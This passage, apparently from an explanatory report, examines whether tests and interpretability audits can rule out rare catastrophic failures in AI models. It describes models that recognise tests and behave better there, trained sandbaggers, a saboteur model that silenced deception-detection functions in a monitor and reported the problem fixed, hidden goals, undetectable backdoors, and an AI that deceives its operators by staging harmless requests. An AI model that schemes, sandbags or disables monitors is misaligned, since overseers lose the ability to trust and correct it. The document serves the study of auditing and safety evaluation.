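If reviewers notice only half the failures, the limit doubles. Nobody knows how often reviewers would notice a kind of failure they had never thought of.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened

Developers can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so a prompt it almost always refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each of the answer's tokens, without waiting for the model to produce the answer.

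Much of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. A larger batch of prompts tends to contain a worse one, and Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises with the size of the batch in a regular way. Invented numbers show the pattern:

| Prompts in the batch | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
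| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |

The first two probabilities are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. Each tenfold increase in the batch multiplies the exponent by three quarters, so the next two are 10^(−4.5) and about 10^(−3.4). Developers who measured only the first two rows could predict the others. The actual method uses the ten highest probabilities in a batch, transforms them so that this pattern becomes a straight line, and extends the line.

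The researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit such instructions. They did this for two Claude models and their earlier versions without chatbot training. Of the forecasts, 72 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by much more. Forecasts that are too low would give developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

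Across different kinds of behaviour, the method worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had tested. If it worked equally well at larger scales, a billion tests might support a forecast for a trillion uses. But researchers can only forecast a behaviour they know how to recognise. They also assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones.

A backdoor would be especially hard to forecast. If its trigger is an exact password, for example, the probability of the bad behaviour might be close to zero on every prompt without the password and close to one on every prompt with it. A sample of prompts without the password would then show no rising trend to extrapolate.

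### When a model recognises a test

The rule of three assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use, but recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published findings from its tests of models before release. In 96 percent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this as part of a broader weakening of the properties that let people oversee AI systems. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

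Suppose a model recognises 96 percent of tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. Developers run a million tests and see no failures. Only the 40,000 tests that the model did not recognise are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, so the upper limit on its failure rate there rises from 3 to 75 in a million. If it recognised every test, even a trillion tests without a failure would provide no evidence about ordinary use.

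AISI's 96 percent does not show that this happened. A model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it would have otherwise. A model that was just as suspicious in real use also could not reliably behave well only in tests. The risk comes from a model that can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently because of it.

Measurements of that difference have found it in both directions. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests with their responses to comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring improved its results substantially, and giving it a false objective made them worse. Some models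 had apparently failed because they misunderstood the test's purpose. If so, the tests made them look more dangerous than they were.

A quick experiment by a pseudonymous researcher suggests that other models look safer in tests. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment used one task, which peralice chose because it was likely to show an effect, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

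Interpretability can help here because it lets researchers look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, even when it doesn't say so. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's use of interpretability tools on transcripts of Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the tools connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimated whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the failure rate from the tests to get the rate in real use.

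### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

A calculated probability also depends on the argument behind it. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report has really calculated the chance of a catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The overall chance has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

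Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that a catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again at one in a thousand. The overall chance is:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) = about 0.000001

This is one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change it.

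A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also mention a bug in a widely used search procedure in the Java programming language. It went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

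Physicists have met the same problem with particle colliders, which some people feared might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Taken literally, that number leaves no room for an error in the physics. It may well be right to ignore the risk, but that decision would have to rest on confidence in the argument, and nobody can be nearly confident enough in an argument to justify a number that small.

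Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for error in an argument nearly always raises a risk estimate as small as one in a billion. The argument could also have overstated the risk, but there is almost no room for the true figure to be lower. Safety arguments are still useful, because a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses reduces the chance that both are wrong.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into those of theory, model and calculation. In a safety argument based on interpretability, the theory might be that models represent dangerous aims as features. The model might be an SAE that is supposed to have found those features, and the calculation might be the labelling and counting. If researchers were 99 percent confident in each, given the ones before it, their confidence in the whole argument would be:

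0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = about 97 percent

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion if the argument is sound, but one in a hundred if it is flawed. If there is a 3% chance that it is flawed, the overall chance of a catastrophe is about 3 in 10,000. Heap and colleagues found that standard scores for SAEs were often similar on trained and random networks, which shows that this sort of flaw is a real possibility.

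### What AI companies commit to

AI companies generally describe catastrophic risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether its models might have severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with their developer's. It rates hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in all settings as "very unlikely". It rates other safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if a model did have such aims. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

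These phrases do not correspond to fixed probabilities. If "very unlikely" meant 5 percent and "somewhat likely" meant 60 percent, the chance that a model had hidden aims and that the safeguards would not hold would be:

0.05 × 0.4 = 2 percent

The chance of a catastrophe would be lower, because the model would also have to attempt one and be capable of it. But "very unlikely" does not normally mean one in a billion.

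A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic attributed the change to the incidents in cybersecurity tests, which had made the company less certain. These ratings don't show whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm but sets no maximum probability. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains what the company can learn from tests, from monitoring and from audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and where each falls short.

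Companies have a good reason to avoid numbers, since they could not back up a claim that the risk is one in a billion. But a rough range, with reasons, would let outsiders compare the risk with those governments accept elsewhere and see whether later evidence had changed the estimate.

### Is it inconsistent to ask this of AI?

Some people may think it unfair to demand such low failure rates of AI. Governments keep nuclear weapons without showing that the yearly chance of an accidental war is below one in a billion, and regulators license reactors with much higher yearly failure rates than that. Refusing to use AI can also do harm, for instance by delaying a medical treatment. Taken to an extreme, the demand would forbid almost anything that somebody could link to a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who promises or threatens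 something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over the money.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk and the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that the problem is not relevant to AI because the probabilities given by people who worry about AI are far from tiny. Those probabilities rest on contested judgement, but the shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials either, and decision-makers often have to use rough estimates because doing nothing is also a choice. Governments sometimes take even tiny probabilities seriously. Ord and colleagues note that governments spend large sums assessing the risk of a large asteroid impact, which experts put at about one in a billion per year.

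Much of the apparent inconsistency comes from comparing a rate per use with a rate per year. Suppose that regulators allowed AI the same yearly chance of a catastrophe as 400 reactors that only just met the benchmark for a large release, which is 1 in 250. At a billion uses a day, the limit per use would be:

0.004 / 365 billion = about 1 in 91 trillion

The number is so small because people use AI so often, not because the standard is stricter. The standard would even be lenient if an AI catastrophe could do more harm than a reactor accident.

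Developers could make the requirement easier to meet by restricting access to dangerous tools and systems. If only one use in a million could then lead to a catastrophe, there would be 365,000 such uses a year, and by the same calculation the limit for each would be about 1 in 91 million. By the rule of three, showing that a model met that limit would take about 270 million clean tests, fewer than the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched. The result would count only if the tests resembled those risky uses closely enough that the model behaved the same way in both.

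## Can inspection show that a dangerous mechanism is absent?

Since testing cannot establish failure rates as low as a catastrophic risk requires, researchers would have to inspect a model and show that it has no dangerous mechanism. That is much harder than finding one that is there. Researchers can show that a model has a hidden goal by finding one clear example, which they can check by experiment. To show that a model has none, they would have to look everywhere such a goal could be and recognise it in any form.

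In a test of Anthropic's own audits, the auditor was more confident about which models were saboteurs than about which were harmless. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor five versions of Claude, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. Asked to repair a crashing program that monitors AI models for deception, one of the three made the detection functions return nothing and reported the problem fixed. After reading transcripts like this, the auditor was more than 97 percent sure that each of the three was a saboteur. For the two harmless models, the auditor would say only that the chance of sabotage was below 50 percent. The audit examined behaviour, not activations, but an auditor who searches a model's features and finds nothing also can't confidently rule out a dangerous mechanism.

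### Nanda's reasons for doubt

In May 2025, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability will probably not provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, tentatively defining "highly reliable" as a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive AI can easily fake what it says but would struggle to fake its internal processes. Nanda used to accept this argument, but now thinks it holds interpretability to a lower standard than black-box methods. Inspection also has serious problems even if a model hides nothing.

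Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers can misread the features they do find. No one has a ground truth, a record of what the model is really doing, to check explanations against. When researchers search for a deceptive circuit and find none, they cannot easily tell whether it is absent or they overlooked it. Nanda is more hopeful that interpretability could show that a model is misaligned, but thinks we would learn little from failing to show it.

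Nanda also points out that most of the best results come from toy or outdated models. Nanda expects that researchers can scale the methods up, but only with a lot of work by language models, which would introduce their own errors. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that inspection tools don't detect.

Better tools would miss fewer features, and more computing power would help with larger models, but the lack of a ground truth is harder to fix. Without one, researchers cannot measure how much their tools still miss. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

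Nanda is not very confident in this forecast, because future research could produce new ways of training or interpreting models that would change it. Nanda also felt unable to predict what large numbers of advanced AI systems could discover by working on interpretability, perhaps by inspecting every SAE feature in detail. That possibility is less remote than it was in 2025, as AI agents now write and test descriptions of neurons. Nanda has similar doubts about black-box methods, and recommends using interpretability as one safeguard among several.

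### What a clean audit is worth

A clean audit is more reassuring when audits rarely miss hidden goals. Suppose developers think there is a 10 percent chance that their model has a hidden goal, and their audit catches 90 percent of such models and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models like theirs, 100 would have a hidden goal. The audit would catch 90 of these and pass the other 10, along with the 900 models without one. A model that passes therefore has a 10 in 910 chance of having a hidden goal, or about 1.1 percent.

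In general, if the audit catches a share d of the models with hidden goals, Bayes' rule gives:

chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit = 0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

If d is 99.999 percent, the chance is about one in 900,000. But developers would need evidence that their audit is that good. They could get it by training models with known hidden goals and counting how many the audit catches. By the rule of three, they would need about 300,000 such models, and the audit would have to catch every one.

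| Share of hidden goals the audit catches | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit | Test models needed to confirm that share, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1 in 91 | 30 |
| 99 percent | 1 in 900 | 300 |
| 99.9 percent | 1 in 9,000 | 3,000 |
| 99.999 percent | 1 in 900,000 | 300,000 |

If the audit missed even one test model, developers would need about 474,000 to support the same claim.

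The starting figure of 10 percent is invented, and the results change roughly in proportion to it. With a starting figure of 1 percent, a model that passes an audit that catches 90 percent of hidden goals still has about a 0.1 percent chance of having one. False alarms make less difference to a clean result. If the audit also flagged a tenth of the harmless models, the original 1.1 percent would rise only to 1.2 percent. But half of the flagged models would then be harmless, and developers might get used to explaining the warnings away.

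### Blind auditing games

Researchers have started running blind auditing games to measure how often audits succeed. One team trains a model to have a known problem, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In a game that Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025, the researchers trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and to keep this goal secret. The auditors' techniques included using SAEs and getting the model to write the user's side of a conversation, where it might reveal things that it would hide in its own replies. Three of the four teams found the goal.

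The game was a success for auditing, and SAEs contributed to it. But the four teams examined only one model, so the result shows that people can find a hidden goal but doesn't measure what share of hidden goals they would find.

People also cannot replay a game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes AI agents that can, because each run starts with no memory of the last. A single agent solved the 2025 game 13 percent of the time, and the rate rose to 42 percent when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a search of the model's training data were key to winning. Anthropic cautions that it developed the agents on the same game, so they may do worse on a new one.

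*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, in which three of the five models were harmless. A red team trained the other two to sandbag, meaning to do worse on tests than they could. It also gave some models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors had 160 hours of working time between them to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply linear probes for deception. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three harmless models of sandbagging.

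The probes had correctly flagged deception in one sandbagger, but double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors could not tell which warnings to trust. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors found the sandbagger they had missed. Training on a single worked example of the test task restored its full performance. But the same training also improved some harmless models, and the auditors still got only two of the five right.

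Taylor and colleagues say that they cannot give statistical guarantees from ten models, including five from a practice game. Their auditors had 240 hours for five models, or 48 hours each. At that pace, a trial of 300,000 models would take 14.4 million hours, about a year's work for 7,200 people. AI agents could do the work much faster, but the trial would then measure how reliable the agents are.

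Treutlein and colleagues' human auditor did much better, sorting all five models correctly within two hours. An AI agent had already tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. The agent's report flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because it lost the clearest evidence when summarising so many conversations. The human auditor found that evidence by reading the transcripts the agent had scored as most worrying.

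That game was easier because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide. Three catches out of three are also weak evidence of how often such an audit would fail. If the miss rate were 63 percent, the audit would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all three.

### The benchmarks of 2026

Larger collections of test models give better but less encouraging estimates. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

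The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58 percent with the best extra tool, a black-box tool in which another language model wrote many varied texts for the audited model to continue. SAEs provided little benefit overall. The average success rate across all tools was 22 percent on the models that were hardest to audit.

SAEs helped in one case. The auditing agent detected a model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 ordinary audits, but in 8 of 16 when it could see SAE features. Features for AI governance had prompted it to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. In another case, SAE features pointed to programming contests, a good clue because the model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on coding tests. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and did not discover the cheating. A tool can therefore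 find a relevant feature that the auditor fails to interpret.

The 58 percent is not the catch rate the Bayesian formula needs, because every model in the benchmark had something to find, and an agent that always makes ten guesses would make ten about a harmless model too. If we used it anyway, a clean audit would lower a 10 percent chance of a hidden goal only to about 4.5 percent. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger agent would probably do better.

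Another benchmark, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), tested whether interpretability tools help when a model's own explanation doesn't. It used 720 small models trained to apply a hidden rule to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and some learned to confidently give a false one. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

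When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they were false or missing, the best tools, which estimate how strongly each fact in the input affects the answer, improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. The rules were also simple, each depending on at most four of the ten facts. Zhong and colleagues conclude that methods that perform poorly under such favourable conditions are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real models.

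### How planted goals differ from natural ones

All these results come from behaviours that researchers planted, usually with a short round of extra training. A goal that arose during a model's original training might be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, while a goal that arose naturally might be spread more widely.

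In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a flaw matters for detecting it. A "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study it. They gave small models harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any conversation about the military, using seven training methods that produced each quirk about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

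The oracles identified the quirk 41 percent of the time on average. The rate fell to 16 percent when the researchers instead had a model learn the quirk by imitating another model's answers, and to 11 percent when they worked the quirk into the data for a stage of the model's normal training. That last method is probably closest to how an unintended goal would arise. The tools did best when they could compare the model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk, but such a version may not exist for a goal that arises naturally.

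Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that the extra training often damages a model, so that it repeats itself or loses general knowledge. They studied 19 models from the *Lottery* collection with a tool called the logit lens, which translates a layer's activations into words as if that layer were the model's last. The tool revealed quirks more clearly in models that had kept more of their general abilities. Damaged test models could therefore make the tool look worse than it would be on a real model.

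Some planted behaviours are also weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. An audit may fail on one of the other six because there was little behaviour to find.

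Benchmark scores could therefore be too high or too low as estimates for natural goals, and nobody knows by how much. This limits what even 300,000 test models could show. Suppose that 1 percent of natural goals are unlike any planted goal, and that audits always miss them. Audits could still catch all 300,000 planted goals, but the chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit would be at least 1 in 900, a thousand times the estimate from the trial.

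### Backdoors that no audit can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves a limit on what an audit can detect when a backdoor is planted deliberately. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard to solve with any feasible amount of computing. If these assumptions hold, a malicious trainer can add to any machine learning model a backdoor that nobody could detect by testing the model's inputs and outputs. For certain learning methods that use randomly generated features, the trainer can also hide the backdoor from someone who has the complete model and its training data.

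So no audit can be guaranteed to detect every backdoor in every possible model. This matters most to a government or company that has to judge a model trained by somebody it doesn't trust.

The theorem has much weaker implications for ordinary training. It assumes that someone deliberately hides a backdoor and, in the version that defeats full inspection, tampers with the random numbers used in training. If a model developed a bad goal by accident, nobody would have hidden that goal. It might still be hard to find, but the theorem gives no reason to think it would be cryptographically protected. The result about full inspection also covers only particular learning methods, which are much simpler than the training of a large language model.

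Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this protection is not available to every attacker. The theorem covers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which tell it when to behave badly. If the model can learn the backdoor's trigger from those labels, so can a defender who has as many labelled examples and repeats the attacker's training. If the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails. Kaneko found the same pattern in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

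This is good news for defenders who already have examples of the trigger, perhaps from an attack that somebody noticed. But it is about working out what the trigger is, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. An auditor who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor has no labelled examples to learn from.

### Deception without a deceptive part

An audit before release could also fail because the dangerous mechanism does not exist yet. The AI in Nate Soares's story gets its requests past review by combining harmless habits in a way that never came up during training, so the combination would not have existed at the time of an earlier audit.

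Soares's main point is that deceiving its operators may help an AI achieve its aims. If so, an AI that is good at discovering useful facts will tend to discover this one. Training may block one route to it but leave others open. The AI in Soares's story ends up sending a dozen small requests first and waiting for a particular weekday.

Soares sees at least two solutions. Developers could build an AI for which deception really would not be a useful way to achieve its aims. Or they could make sure that the AI never combines its habits in a way that exploits deception, which would require a deep understanding of how it combines them. Success with a weaker AI would be poor evidence that they had done this, because a more capable AI has more ways to reach the same result.

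The argument holds only if the AI has aims that deception would serve and can find new ways to pursue them, so it applies mainly to very capable systems. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center replied that people who want honest AI mostly hope to train it to report its own internal processes faithfully, not just to penalise deception. Soares expects a similar difficulty with that approach, since an AI may understand its own processes well and still not care about reporting them.

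Another possible answer is to look for lies instead of deceptive mechanisms. In a separate online discussion, a commenter suggested that researchers could probably learn to read what a model believes about a given fact, then flag every case where it says something that contradicts that belief, however it arrived at the lie. The commenter reasoned that strategic deception always involves intentional lying, so if a detector could catch every lie and found none, the model would not be strategically deceptive. Unlike an audit before release, the detector could run while people used the model, so it could catch combinations of habits that had not existed earlier.

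The commenter did not fully endorse this argument, and a participant in the discussion raised several objections. A model's belief that a safeguard is adequate, or that a program has no security flaws, may be harder to find than its belief that Paris is in France. Researchers would also have to match each statement the model makes to the corresponding belief. And a model could mislead people without lying if it told them what they wanted to hear, regardless of whether it was true. The commenter accepted that this could happen, but thought that models might keep track of the truth even when it didn't determine their answers.

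A reliable lie detector would still be valuable, since many kinds of deception involve a false statement about something the model knows. But it would not have caught the AI in Soares's story, which chose when to send its requests and never had to say anything false.

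## Is a complete explanation impossible in principle?

Auditors miss hidden goals partly because their tools are still crude, and better tools would catch more. But several writers argue that no tool could explain a large model completely. Some rely on theorems about the limits of computation, others on the size of the models or the limits of human thought. How well these arguments work depends on whether people expect a complete explanation only to be accurate on every input, or also to be short, to be the only correct one, or to come from a method that works on any model.

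### Rice's theorem

The newsletter Noetic Engines bases its case on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about programs' behaviour rather than their code. Rice proved that if some programs have a particular behavioural property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No procedure can always tell whether a program will ever print the word "attack". If one existed, it could also tell whether any given program P eventually finishes. You could write a second program that runs P silently and then prints "attack", and use the procedure to check whether that word is ever printed. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it finishes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general version of this proof as part of its argument that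 nobody can verify an AI's alignment.

According to Noetic Engines, the theorem covers any neural network capable of universal computation, meaning one that could run any program given enough time and memory. If so, no amount of feature extraction or circuit tracing could guarantee a full account of what the network will do. The newsletter still supports more funding for interpretability, but it advises policymakers to assume that some danger will remain however good the tools become.

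But Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every program, and researchers may need to understand just one. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never print "attack". The theorem also concerns programs that can run forever, whereas a language model has a fixed number of layers and so always finishes computing the next token. Because the model also accepts prompts only up to a maximum length, somebody could in principle run it on every possible prompt and record the results.

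In practice, nobody could. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of prompts just ten tokens long is:

100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰

Testing all 10⁵⁰ prompts at a billion billion a second would take 10³² seconds, more than 200 trillion times the age of the universe. The resulting list of answers would also not explain why the model gave them.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) worked out when a procedure can always tell whether a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, accepts any input at all. In a safety check, "accepts" could mean "produces a forbidden output". They studied encoders, which read a text and give a verdict on it, because the question is even harder for transformers that also write.

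| Transformer | Can a procedure always answer? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised, with inputs of any length | No | |
| Precision grows slowly with input length | No | |
| Limited input length | Yes | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how the limit is written |
| Fixed precision, with inputs of any length | Yes | Can be NEXPTIME-hard |

Real models have fixed precision and limited input length, so they belong in the last two rows, and the obstacle for them is time. Complexity theorists have proved, without any unproved assumption, that no method can solve every case of a NEXPTIME-hard problem in a reasonable time. Sälzer and colleagues call complete and fully automatic checking of such transformers practically intractable. Incomplete methods, which sometimes fail to give an answer, are still possible.

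*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proves a theorem closer to interpretability, that no procedure can always tell whether a given node in a network is ever active. However, the proof allows an infinite alphabet of possible messages, and a language model's vocabulary is finite.

Rice's theorem applies more naturally to AI agents, which can save notes, run other programs and continue indefinitely. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the theorem to systems that interact with an environment. Suppose a user tells an agent to run a program and send an email when the program finishes. Predicting whether the agent will ever send the email means predicting whether the program will finish, which no procedure can do for every program.

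But this would be true even if researchers understood the agent perfectly, because the uncertainty comes from the program. An engineer can know exactly how a processor works and still not know whether every program it runs will finish. The theorem therefore limits what even a complete explanation could answer. Safety questions are usually narrower than those the theorem covers. Developers want to know what an agent might do over the next year on computers with limited memory, and they can refuse to give it tasks whose outcome they can't predict.

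### The difficulty of finding circuits

A procedure that works in principle is not much use if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Suppose researchers want to find the smallest circuit that, with every other neuron switched off, gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible circuits of 20 neurons, which is far too many to test one at a time.

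No shortcut for finding circuits is likely to work in every case. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that deciding whether a circuit of a given size exists in an MLP is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, but nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly. A quick method for one NP-complete problem would give a quick method for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

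Adolfi and colleagues showed that even a circuit close to the smallest is hard to guarantee. Limiting the network to a few layers does not help either.

Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is harder still, since even checking a proposed circuit requires showing that no input makes it fail. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on one dataset are often not faithful on others. The usual methods are better suited to finding circuits that work on known inputs.

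*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves an even stronger result for abstract neural circuits. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that earlier results on abstract biological networks say much about artificial ones, so they studied MLPs directly.

These results all describe the worst case. They show that any fast method would fail on some networks, but the networks that developers actually train may be easier. Training is also hard in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights would make a three-neuron network classify a set of examples correctly. Developers can still train networks with billions of parameters, because they don't need perfect weights and the cases they meet are usually not the worst ones.

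Similarly, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking simple properties of feed-forward networks is NP-complete, yet software can verify some of these networks. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate their single-input problems into SAT, a standard logic problem that existing solvers often handle well. They could not translate the problem of matching the network on every input in this way.

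Interpretability may not work out as well in practice as training has. Developers can tell that training is working by watching the loss fall. Researchers looking for a circuit that holds on every input have no comparable signal, since a circuit that fails only on rare inputs looks just like one that never fails. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the experiments so far suggest otherwise.

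They also found easier problems that are still useful. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's output on a given input, and to identify at least one neuron the circuit needs to do so. Researchers can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, which takes at most 1,000 steps in a network of 1,000 neurons. The circuit just before the change still reproduces the output, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. But the circuit may include hundreds of neurons that contribute nothing, so it could be a poor explanation. Adolfi and colleagues think a popular automated method for finding circuits mostly solves this easier problem.

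The hardness results concern the search for small circuits. The whole network always reproduces its own behaviour, so researchers already have a complete circuit. They may be unable to reduce it to something they can understand.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems disproved an assumption that computer scientists had often used to estimate how slow the best methods must be. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was about 3-SAT, a version of the SAT puzzle. The puzzle has n statements that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions on them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for this needs a time of at least:

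2^(c × n), for some fixed c greater than zero

OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found with no human input. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, the main part of the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is:

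2^(constant × n × log log n / √(log n))

The exponent now grows only slightly more slowly than n. With base-2 logarithms and the constant ignored, n is multiplied by about 0.97 for a million statements, and by about 0.67 even for 10³⁰ statements. The running time would still be impractically long for any hard puzzle of that size.

The refutation does not affect the NP-hardness of finding circuits. As Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh explain in *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, NP-hardness is strong evidence against a quick method but doesn't indicate how slow the fastest method must be. Researchers used the hypothesis to derive minimum running times. These have now lost their support, though Fortnow notes that they could still be correct.

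The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every NP problem. Fortnow gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Translating it into 3-SAT creates so many extra statements that the improvement disappears. The same could happen with circuits, depending on how many statements the translation needs.

Adolfi and colleagues' results about networks with few layers rely on another assumption, about how hard it is to find k points in a graph that are all connected to each other. *Lower bounds for parameterized problems*, a set of lecture slides, lists this assumption separately from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis implies the assumption, but disproving the hypothesis does not disprove the assumption.

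### Several explanations for one network

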